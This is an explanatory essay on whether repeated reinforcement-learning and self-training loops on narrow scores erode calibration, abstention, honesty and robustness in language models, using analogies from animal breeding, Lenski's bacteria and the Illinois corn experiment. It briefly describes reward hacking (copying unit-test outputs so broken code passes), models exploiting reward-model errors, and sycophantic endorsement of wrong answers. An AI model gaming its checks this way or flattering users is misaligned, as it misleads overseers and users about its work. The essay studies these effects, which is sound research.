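# Does repeated optimization on a narrow score degrade the qualities it does not measure?

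## The question and how training on a score works

Developers improve many AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, by repeatedly scoring their answers and training on the scores. The model answers a set of problems, a checking program or a human rater gives each answer a numerical score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers. Much of these models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this kind of training.

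The scorer is whatever assigns the number. Most scorers are narrow, meaning they measure only one or a few of the qualities people care about. For example, a program that compares a final answer with an answer key checks only whether the two match. Two models that solve the same problems therefore receive the same score, even if one flags its shaky answers and the other presents every guess as fact. Flagging shaky answers is an unmeasured property in this case. The question is whether repeated training on a narrow score degrades such properties, chiefly calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right), honesty, and robustness (good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs).

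Plant and animal breeders have done something similar for over a century. A breeder weighs the birds, breeds from the heaviest, and repeats this with their offspring. A breeder keeps animals, while a trainer keeps answers and alters a single model to produce more of them, but both repeatedly favour whatever scores well. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) showed that natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn) fit one equation, in which a matrix sets how far each trait or parameter moves in response to a push toward better performance. Frank presents the equation as a way to describe change, without making an empirical prediction. The similarity makes breeding records a reasonable place to look for warnings, but whether a particular model's calibration will suffer depends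 on what the matrix contains, which has to be measured case by case.

### One round of the loop

In a self-training loop, a model generates outputs, a scorer rates them, and the model trains on the result before the next round. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran such a loop on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, with 7,473 grade-school word problems.

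1. Generate. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that the eight differed, for nearly 60,000 in all.
2. Score. A program pulled out each final number and compared it with the known answer.
3. Keep. In the version closest to common practice, every solution with the right final number went into the training set. There were 46,836 of them, about 78%.
4. Train. The model made one pass over the kept solutions, which shifted its probabilities toward text like them.
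5. Repeat. The updated model wrote the solutions for the next round. Zhang ran five rounds.

The choice of which solutions to keep determines how the loop changes the model. When Zhang instead kept one solution per problem at random, the model ended up less accurate than when it started.

Variants of this loop differ in how they sample, train and score. According to *V-STaR* (2024), STaR, an early loop from 2022, generated one solution per problem in each round and kept it if it was correct. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), Wu, Li and Liu sampled 50 answers per problem and, in some runs, trained the model on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, moving it toward the right answer and away from the wrong one. Other loops score answers without an answer key. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists loops that filter by a written set of safety principles, by majority vote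 among the model's own answers, or by the model's own judgment of its work.

### Reinforcement learning as the same loop

The simplest training loops discard low-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning instead uses the score as a weight, making high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Its two main forms for language models differ in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people would prefer, and it expresses each prediction as a single number. The language model then trains to raise that number. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code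 and checks its output). Developers wanted this partly because language models learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this problem as worst on inputs unlike those the reward model learned from. But verifiable rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality", according to a statistical review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

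Ordinary reinforcement learning is a repeated process, like a self-training loop, because each update uses answers that the current model has just written. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *ReAPO* (2026) calls the most popular approach to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), draws a group of answers to each problem, scores each answer 0 or 1, and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences, and the updated model then writes the next group. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) explains that, without the technical extras, this amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own answers, with positive weights on the right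 ones and negative weights on the wrong ones. A single run can use about a million scored answers.

Trainers often add a brake. The KL penalty is a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximize becomes

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the reference},$$

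where KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities lie and β sets the strength of the brake. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, derives the ideal solution: multiply the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Take a problem that the reference model gets right 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 1, the share of right answers rises to about 40%. With β at 0.1 it passes 99.9%.

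Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If modest and boastful right answers were equally common there, they stay equally common. But if right answers are boastful more often than wrong ones, training makes boasting more common even though the score doesn't measure it. The formula describes an ideal end point on one problem. Real training adjusts one set of network weights that serves every problem, so practice on arithmetic can change how the model behaves in unrelated conversations.

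Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, and Lambert's lecture reports the same of GLM-5 and of the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Lambert's own team left the penalty out after finding that a small one made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert is fairly unconcerned about this, arguing that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than reward models and that a model learning from its own samples tends to settle on solutions close to where it started. Those are good reasons to worry less about gamed scores and forgotten skills, but they are less reassuring about a property that no verifier covers. A small overall change in the model can still include a large change in, say, how often it admits ignorance.

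### Calibration, abstention, honesty and robustness

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the answers it holds:

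$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 0 points, and each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 15 points. If the model had given all twenty answers at 60% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but its score against an answer key would still have been 12 out of 20.

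*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of ECE. First, the result depends on the number of bins. If nine of the ten answers at 60% had been right, two separate bins would each show a gap of 30 points, while one bin holding all twenty answers would show an average confidence of 75%, an accuracy of 75%, and no error. Second, a model with high accuracy can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help users find the wrong 5%.

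Strong models are often accurate without being well calibrated. In a 2026 audit of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. A model's probabilities can also be badly off but still help distinguish the problems it can solve from those it can't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its probabilities were far too high, but more often than not it had given higher ones to the problems it did resolve.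 None of these three tests compared a model before and after training on a score, so they don't establish what causes the gap between accuracy and calibration.

Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. Refusal here means declining a request because it is harmful, though some papers use "refusal" for both. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Qwen2.5 family of a model that lost the habit of abstaining without losing accuracy. On a set of hard factual questions, the ordinary version left 2,492 without a usable answer, while the version trained to reason left 63. Both were about 17% accurate on the questions that both attempted. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since a related model trained only to imitate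 another model's reasoning left 76 without a usable answer.

A model is honest if it does not assert or imply anything that contradicts the information it has. It can be honest but inaccurate, as when it repeats a mistake from its training text. A model is dishonest if it answers a question correctly when asked neutrally but then endorses the opposite answer because the user seems to want it, even though it would do well on a neutral quiz. Honesty is harder to test than calibration because the tester needs evidence of what information the model had, as well as what it wrote.

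Robustness means keeping good behaviour on inputs unlike those used in training. Lambert's lecture recounts an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate streets using compass directions, then tested them with left and right instead. The starting model scored 80.8% on the switched task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples, lowered that result to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a score, raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. Imitation caused the loss of robustness in this experiment, so brittleness in a model is not necessarily a result of training on a score.

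### Incomplete scores, wrong scores and unrewarded tests

An incomplete score correctly measures only part of what matters. All 46,836 solutions that Zhang kept ended in the correct number, but about 34% failed when Zhang checked their reasoning with a second program. The program recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and applied rules such as requiring counts of people to be whole numbers. In one illustration, the working contains 9 × 5 = 50 but the final answer is still the correct 45. The 34% figure is rough because the program passes any arithmetic it cannot parse and tracks quantities by simple text matching, which may also reject sound work. The answer key was accurate but did not cover reasoning, so the remedy is to score the reasoning as well.

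A wrong score gives high marks to answers that fail at what it was meant to measure. For example, a model can copy the expected outputs of unit tests into its code, so that the program passes the tests but does not work. Getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Adding a second quality to the score does not fix the problem if the faulty part still rewards these answers. Whether a score is wrong or incomplete depends on what the developer uses it for. Zhang's answer key is incomplete for a developer who wants correct answers, but for one who uses correct answers as a stand-in for sound reasoning, it is wrong about a third of the time.

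A team can also test a property without including it in the reward. Measuring calibration every week doesn't change training by itself, but it gives the team a chance to intervene. Tu and colleagues recommend tracking ECE and abstention alongside accuracy, and considering stopping early if calibration worsens, even if the reward is still rising. If the team uses the test to decide which version to release, it is weakly selecting for the tested property. An unrewarded property doesn't have to decline. In the same set of comparisons, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from.

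A property can degrade unnoticed only if the score rises and nobody measures the property. If the score fell too, the developers would notice and stop. In the loops Wu and colleagues studied, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose over the rounds, while the variety of solutions and the performance on unfamiliar problems fell. Wu and colleagues detected the decline because they ran tests that the training did not use. Any other loss reported in the literature was found the same way, so the literature gives little idea of how many losses have gone unnoticed.

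## How selection on one trait changes others

Animal breeders can often predict how selecting for one trait will change another. They need to know how strongly they are selecting, how much of the variation in each trait is inherited, and how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. Much the same arithmetic describes an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which selects among answers instead of animals.

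### The breeder's equation

The simplest prediction concerns the selected trait itself:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

The selection differential, S, is the average of the animals the breeder keeps minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the offspring's average minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation due to additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and so pass reliably from parent to offspring. Suppose a flock averages 2.0 kg, the birds the breeder keeps average 2.5 kg, and the heritability of weight is 0.36. Then S is 0.5 kg, R is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 kg, and the next generation averages 2.18 kg. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like better feed, which their chicks don't inherit.

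*Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) describes the extreme case in which all the differences in height come from the environment. Even if individuals above a certain height never reproduce, the next generation will be as tall as the last.

To compare traits measured in different units, breeders divide S by the trait's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) to get the selection intensity, i. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, i depends only on the share kept as parents. *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth* gives values of 1.4 for keeping the best 20%, 1.76 for the best 10% and 2.06 for the best 5%. Keeping 5% instead of 20% therefore increases the response by less than 50%.

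### Correlated response

Selecting on one trait, X, can also change a trait that the breeder ignores, Y. Breeders call this change the correlated response:

$$CR_Y = i \, h_X \, h_Y \, r_G \, \sigma_{PY}.$$

- $CR_Y$ is the change in the average of Y over one generation.
- $i$ is the selection intensity on X.
- $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- $r_G$ is the genetic correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.
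- $\sigma_{PY}$ is the standard deviation of Y across the animals as measured. The P stands for phenotype, the trait as it appears.

Heavy hens might have weak legs because the same genes cause both traits, or because heavy hens live in crowded pens. Only the genetic cause carries over to their chicks, so the lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits* warn against using the hens' measurements alone to predict how breeding for weight will affect leg strength. That effect, called the correlated response, can be positive, negative or zero whatever the measurements show.

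The notes instead use breeding values, the parts of an animal's traits that it passes on. Selection raises the average breeding value for X by $i \, h_X \sigma_{AX}$, where $\sigma_{AX}$ is the standard deviation of those breeding values. The factor $h_X$ is included because an animal's measured X is only a partial guide to its genes. For each unit increase in X's breeding value, Y's changes on average by the covariance of the two breeding values divided by the variance of X's, which equals $r_G \sigma_{AY}/\sigma_{AX}$. Multiplying this slope by the increase in X's breeding value gives $i \, h_X r_G \sigma_{AY}$, which matches the formula above because $\sigma_{AY}$ equals $h_Y \sigma_{PY}$.

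Take a breeder who keeps the best 20% on X, with both heritabilities at 0.36 and a genetic correlation of -0.3. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so

$$CR_Y = 1.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times (-0.3) \times \sigma_{PY} \approx -0.15\,\sigma_{PY}.$$

X rises by about half a standard deviation per generation and Y falls by about 0.15. A breeder could easily miss a change that small, but if these rates held for ten generations, Y would fall by 1.5 standard deviations, and the average animal would be at about the 7th percentile of the original population. Geneticists use the same reasoning in current breeding work. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* measures everything in genetic standard deviations, so the correlated response is the direct response times the genetic correlation.

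### Where genetic correlations come from, and why they change

Two traits can share inherited variation because one gene affects both, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, a gene that speeds up overall growth will raise an animal's weight at birth, at weaning and at one year. Two traits can also vary together because the genes affecting them are close to each other on a chromosome, so parents tend to pass them on together. According to the draft textbook chapter *Genetic Correlations and Correlated Response*, most genetic correlations come from pleiotropy.

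How long the problem lasts depends on its cause. Chromosomes swap segments when animals form eggs and sperm, so over the generations a gene for heavy muscle can separate from a neighbouring gene for weak legs. But if a single gene causes both effects, swapping can't separate them, and the breeder has to find other genes that make up for the harm or accept less progress on the selected trait.

The -0.3 in the example is fairly ordinary. The same chapter gives correlations of about -0.2 to -0.3 between litter size and piglet birth weight in pigs, and -0.2 to -0.4 between the number and weight of a hen's eggs. Some side effects are welcome. The depth of a pig's loin muscle and the leanness of its carcass have a correlation of about 0.6, so selecting for either improves both.

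These values describe a population at one moment, and selection changes them. A gene with two variants contributes to a trait's variance, and to the covariance between two traits, in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one variant. If selection raises a variant's frequency from 50% to 90%, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and both contributions shrink by nearly two-thirds. Once every animal carries only that variant, the gene contributes nothing to either.

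A correlation can therefore weaken, strengthen or change sign, depending on which genes lose their variation first. Selecting on two traits at once tends to make their correlation more negative, because selection quickly spreads variants that improve both traits and removes those that harm both, leaving mostly variants that improve one at the other's expense. Walsh (2016) teaches in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that the starting genetic variances usually predict a few generations well but have essentially no predictive power in the long term, once the frequencies of gene variants have changed significantly. The earlier figure of 1.5 standard deviations is therefore an extrapolation, and a breeder would have to re-estimate the inputs along the way.

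### Trade-off and neglect

An unselected trait can also decline without any genetic correlation, because nothing maintains it. The classic puzzle is why some cave animals lost their eyes. Selection may have removed them because eyes can be injured or infected, which makes them a liability in the dark. Or eyes may not matter there, so animals with damaged eye genes leave as many offspring as any others and the damage builds up. Biologists call the first process antagonistic pleiotropy (a trade-off) and the second mutation accumulation (neglect).

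How to prevent the loss depends on whether it comes from a trade-off or from neglect. Under a trade-off, faster progress on the selected trait means faster decline in the other, and stopping the decline slows that progress. When the cause is neglect, the decline depends on time and the rate of random damage. Occasionally weeding out the worst cases might be enough to prevent it, with little effect on the main trait.

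The best-known attempt to tell them apart uses bacteria. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose is the only food that the founding strain could use. Each day the researchers move 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, and the cells that grow fastest on glucose leave the most descendants. Growth on glucose is in effect the narrow score, and the ability to grow on other foods does not raise it. After 20,000 generations, the populations' competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

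In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, a dissertation from Lenski's laboratory, Cooper (2000) examined how the populations' ability to use foods other than glucose had changed. Cooper and Lenski published the central result in *Nature* the same year. If trade-offs caused the losses, most should occur early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest, and the same abilities should disappear across populations. If neglect caused them, they should accumulate slowly and vary among populations, but accumulate much faster in three populations where faulty DNA repair had raised mutation rates about 100-fold.

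Cooper tested the bacteria on plates containing many foods and a dye that responds to the cells' respiration. Use of nine foods had declined in parallel across the populations by generation 2,000, and use of 16 had by generation 10,000, with no further increase in that number by 20,000. The high-mutation populations were not significantly worse than the rest, although Cooper had estimated that two of them should have gathered at least 70 detectable neutral mutations by generation 10,000, against about one in an ordinary population. These results suggested that the declines came from trade-offs rather than from neutral mutations.

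Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, used a different test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they repeated the dye assay, it showed a decline even on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. So they measured growth rates directly, in shaken cultures more like the original flasks. The table counts the combinations of strain and food in which growth was faster or slower than the ancestor's.

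| Populations | 20,000 generations: faster / slower | 50,000 generations: faster / slower |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 118 / 58 | 80 / 52 |
| High mutation rate | 47 / 41 | 39 / 115 |
| All | 165 / 99 | 119 / 167 |

At 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses, even though Leiby and Marx had chosen mostly foods on which the earlier assay showed declines. By 50,000 generations, losses outnumbered gains, but only because of the high-mutation populations, which had become more numerous. Five of the seven high-mutation strains grew more slowly, or not at all, on nearly every alternative food. Cooling the cultures from 37°C to 30°C restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a high-mutation strain had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, compared with 6 of 23 such cases in the other strains. This is consistent with random damage, since mutations often make proteins less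 stable and heat makes that worse.

In *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the new results, Cooper (2014) accepted that respiration is a less reliable measure than growth and that the high-mutation populations had become specialists because neutral mutations damaged abilities they were not using. Cooper still attributed the early parallel losses to trade-offs. An ordinary population acquires about one mutation per thousand generations, so damage from neutral mutations had barely begun when those losses appeared.

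That seems right for some foods, and the loss of the ability to use ribose, a sugar, shows how mutation and selection can both contribute. All 12 populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations. Cooper's dissertation traced the loss to deletions that arose unusually often and also spread by selection, because they gave the cells a small advantage on glucose.

Trade-offs look less common than biologists used to assume. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (Sane, Miranda and Agashe, 2018) examined 80 single mutations in *E. coli* that had arisen under weak selection. About 46% affected growth on more than one food, but only 11% helped on one and hurt on another. Among beneficial mutations, about 4% had such opposing effects. The effects of neglect also vary between populations. *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution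 Experiment* (Maddamsetti, 2022) followed Lenski's populations for 62,750 generations and found that the metabolic enzymes that selection kept in working order differed from one population to another.

### The Price equation

The breeder's equation assumes animals, genes and heritabilities. The Price equation, which George Price published in the 1970s, covers anything whose members contribute unequally to what comes next. Let $q_i$ be the share of type i in a population, $w_i$ its fitness (how much each member contributes to the next population) and $z_i$ its value for some trait. The average fitness is $\bar w$ and the average trait value is $\bar z$. After selection, type i accounts for the share

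$$q_i' = q_i \, \frac{w_i}{\bar w}.$$

If descendants have exactly their parents' trait values, the average changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i = \frac{\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \bar w \, \bar z}{\bar w} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

The last step uses the definition of covariance as the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Covariance is positive when high values of w and z tend to occur together, and negative when high values of one tend to occur with low values of the other.

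Offspring usually differ from their parents, so the full equation has a second term, $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar w$, which is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, attributes the first term to selection and the second to everything else, including mutation and imperfect inheritance.

Suppose three breeding pairs average 2, 3 and 4 kg and leave zero, one and two chicks respectively. The average pair weighs 3 kg, but weighting each pair by its number of chicks raises that to 3.67 kg. The selection term is the difference, 0.67 kg. It equals the selection differential S, which Orive (2018) writes in teaching notes as the covariance of trait and fitness divided by average fitness. With a heritability of 0.36, the chicks grow up only 0.24 kg heavier than the old average, so the second term is 0.24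 − 0.67 = −0.43 kg. If z is instead the breeding value for leg strength, the selection term gives the correlated response.

Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank, who had earlier called the equation a tautology himself, agrees that it is true by definition but defends it as a useful way of separating selection from other causes. The criticism does point to a practical limit, since the equation gives the change over one step from that step's covariance but doesn't contain enough information to work out the covariance at the next step.

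### The same identity in trained models

In its ideal form, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. This has the same form as the step from $q_i$ to $q_i'$ above, with exp(reward/β) as the fitness. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derived how this update affects properties that the reward does not measure. They asked whether training on mathematics and code makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, but their derivation applies to any property that an answer can have or lack.

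They treat the model as choosing among a finite set of paths, or general courses that an answer can take. For a given prompt, path r has a success rate g(r) and a rate s(r) at which its answers have the property in question. The ideal trained model gives each path the probability

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, w(r)}{\operatorname{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = \exp\!\left(\frac{g(r)}{\beta}\right),$$

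where "ref" marks the reference model. The trained model's average for the property is then $\operatorname{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]/\operatorname{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the reference model's average gives

$$\operatorname{E}_{*}[s] - \operatorname{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\operatorname{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

This is Price's selection term. Cho and colleagues state their theorem as an upper bound on how large the change can be, but their proof establishes an equality, which is more useful because it also gives the direction of the change.

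The result depends on the strong assumption that, for a given prompt, training can change how often the model takes each path but not that path's success rate or safety rate. This assumption sets the second term of Price's equation to zero. The identity also describes the optimum of the training objective, and a real run may stop well short of it.

Suppose a model abstains on 30% of its tries at a certain kind of question and is right 40% of the time when it answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, and β is 1. Abstaining then has weight exp(0) = 1 and attempting has weight exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49. The average weight is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.49 ≈ 1.34, so the abstention rate falls to 0.3/1.34, or about 22%. The identity gives the same result, since the covariance between abstaining and weight is about -0.103, and dividing by 1.34 gives a fall of 7.7 percentage points.

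If the developers make the trained model the reference for another round, the weights from each round multiply together. Abstention falls to 16% after two rounds, about 5% after five and 0.8% after ten. It falls by 7.7 percentage points in the first round but by less than 0.4 in the tenth, because by then nearly every response is an attempt, which leaves little variation to select on. Change in a breeding population also slows as its variation runs out.

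With a fixed reference, the optimum would stay at 22% however long training continued. Resetting the reference each round removes that limit, and ten rounds at β = 1 reach the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. The example's penalty is also strong by current standards. Cho and colleagues used β of 0.0001 for their smaller models and 0.001 for their larger one. At those values, the optimum in this example has almost no abstention after one round, so some would remain only if training stopped before reaching the optimum.

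For simplicity, the example treats "attempt an answer" as one path that succeeds or fails by chance. If right and wrong attempts count as separate paths, the first round lowers abstention slightly further, to 20%, and also makes the attempts more accurate.

### Direction, zero covariance and untrained prompts

Under the identity, an unmeasured property can improve or stay the same as well as get worse. If the same model is penalized 1 for each wrong answer, the average attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so attempting has weight exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and one round raises abstention from 30% to 34%. If, without the penalty, abstaining earned 0.4, as much as the average attempt in the original example, the two weights would be equal, the covariance would be zero and abstention would stay at 30%. Cho and colleagues prove a version of this second case, in which the property doesn't change if it is statistically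 independent of the success rate. Independence is an assumption about the reference model and the prompt, and it has to be checked for each property.

When independence fails, the change in the other trait can, at worst, equal the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the abstention example, this limit allows a change of up to 17 points after one round, while the actual fall is 7.7. After ten rounds it allows 64 points, more than the 30 points of abstention the model had to lose. The limit is therefore of little use when training changes a model a lot.

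Abstaining is most valuable on questions the model can never get right. On these questions, attempts and abstentions both earn nothing, so their weights are equal and the identity predicts no change in how often the model abstains. If a model stops abstaining on them after training, the cause must lie outside the selection term.

The likeliest cause is the network weights that all prompts share. Cho and colleagues' proof leaves them out, because it finds the best probabilities for each prompt separately. For a small step of plain gradient training, the change in a property s on any prompt, trained or not, is approximately

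$$\Delta s \approx \eta \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_k}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $\theta_k$ are the network's weights, U is the average reward on the training prompts and η is the step size. In words: for each weight, multiply its effect on the reward by its effect on the property, then add up the products. A weight that affects both arithmetic and abstention is comparable to a gene that affects two traits.

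In both situations, any update can be described by the equation in Frank's 2025 paper on learning algorithms, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the push toward better performance, b collects influences such as momentum (the tendency of an update to continue in the direction of earlier ones), and ξ is random noise. Frank derives Mf from Price's covariance term. In a population, the matrix M holds the variances and covariances of the traits, and its off-diagonal entries turn a push on one trait into movement in another. A single network has no population covariances, so M describes how the training algorithm rescales each step.

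Because the law is only a "partition of change", fitting it successfully to a training run would not be evidence for it. It does provide a list of possible causes to check. A property might fall because the reward pushes against it, which resembles a trade-off. Or the reward might not affect the property, so noise and momentum can move it and nothing in the training restores it, which resembles neglect.

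Cho and colleagues assume that the reward is zero on prompts outside the training tasks. That makes w constant and the predicted change zero, but only if the shared weights are ignored. They then tested how models trained on mathematics and code respond to harmful requests, which measures the effect of the shared weights, which their theorem omits.

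## Illinois corn: a century of selection on kernel content

The longest record of selection on a narrow score comes from corn. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, began testing whether breeding could change the composition of the kernel. The experiment was still running in 2017, and *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004) calls it the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. The researchers also tracked traits they were not selecting on, and several changed a great deal, though the causes are hard to separate.

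### Four strains from one variety

The aims were practical. Smith (1908) explained in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* that livestock feeders wanted corn with more protein, while makers of starch and syrup wanted less. Mills wanted more oil to sell, but too much oil in pigs' feed made the meat soft.

Hopkins began with 163 ears of a local variety called Burr's White. The kernels on each ear had nearly the same composition, so chemists could analyse a few rows and keep the rest for seed. Composition varied widely between ears, with protein ranging from about 83 to 139 grams per kilogram of dry grain (g/kg) and oil from 38 to 60. Hopkins chose the 24 ears highest in protein, the 12 lowest in protein, the 24 highest in oil and the 12 lowest in oil, and planted each group in its own isolated plot. From then on, breeders kept the highest or lowest ears, depending on the strain, saving about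 one in five for most of the experiment.

The breeders selected mainly, but not only, on composition. In the early years they analysed only the best-looking ears, and later they took seed only from the most productive rows, a rule they relaxed in 1921. Winter (1929), in *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition*, thought that composition would have changed faster if the breeders had ignored yield, but that the plants might have become too weak for the selection to continue.

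Weather could also change the kernels' protein content. A drought in 1901 raised it even in the low-protein strain. To check that the strains really differed, Smith's team planted high-protein and low-protein seed side by side in the same hills. Of 137 pairs of ears from the 1899 crop, only ten had more protein in the ear from low-protein seed. According to the University of Illinois' *Data File* (2007), the researchers also analysed the oil strains for protein and the protein strains for oil in every generation, to look for correlated responses.

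### Direct response and failed forecasts

The original corn averaged 109 g/kg of protein and 47 g/kg of oil. After ten generations, protein averaged 143 g/kg in the high-protein strain and 86 in the low-protein strain, while oil averaged 74 g/kg in the high-oil strain and 27 in the low-oil strain. The high-oil strain continued to progress for another 90 generations. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that in trials that grew different generations under the same conditions, its oil rose from 161 g/kg at generation 65 to 224 at generation 100.

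The gain per generation fell only from 2.2 g/kg in the first nine generations to 1.6 after generation 59. Over roughly the same period, the realized heritability (the response divided by the selection differential) fell from 0.50 to 0.08. These figures imply that the breeders kept ears about 4 g/kg above the strain's average at the start and about 20 g/kg above it later. The ears' oil content had become more variable, which made up for much of the lost heritability.

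The low strains reached biological limits. Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. Winter described an ear with only 6.9 g/kg of oil in which 80% of the kernels had no germ. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) reports that by the time selection ended, the low-oil strain had too little oil for the usual method to detect and the low-protein strain had not changed in 30 years. It also reports that both strains germinated poorly.

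Researchers were bad at predicting all this. Edward East made forecasts after 10 generations, Winter after 28, and Woodworth and colleagues after 50. Each covered all four strains, for 12 forecasts in total. When Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, compared them with the results, at least nine were seriously wrong. The last four all failed within ten generations:

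| Strain | Forecast for about generation 60 (g/kg) | Actual (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 195 | 228 |
| Low protein | 44.5 | 49.6 |
| High oil | 161 | 148 |
| Low oil | 10 | 7.7 |

Woodworth and colleagues had expected no further progress in the high-protein and low-oil strains, but both progressed. The low-protein and high-oil strains, for which they had forecast steady progress, changed less than expected.

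Leng then tried the breeder's equation, using the realized heritability from each stretch of about ten generations to predict the next ten. Of 24 predictions, 14 were too high, five were too low and five were reasonably accurate. Some early predictions for the low-oil strain, if extended, implied that its oil would fall to zero within 10 to 20 generations.

Leng estimated oil content more accurately than the breeder's equation by splitting it into the size of the germ and the share of oil within it. In the high-oil strain, recent progress had come mainly from larger germs, and in the low-oil strain from less oil in each germ. Extending these trends from generation 40 to generation 60 gave 149 g/kg for the high-oil strain, while the breeder's equation gave 172 and the actual value was 148. For the low-oil strain, Leng's method gave 6.5 g/kg, while the equation gave 12 and the actual value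 was 7.7. Leng did these calculations after the results were known, and for only two strains, so they are weaker evidence than a true forecast. Still, they suggest that knowing which parts of a trait are changing helps with prediction.

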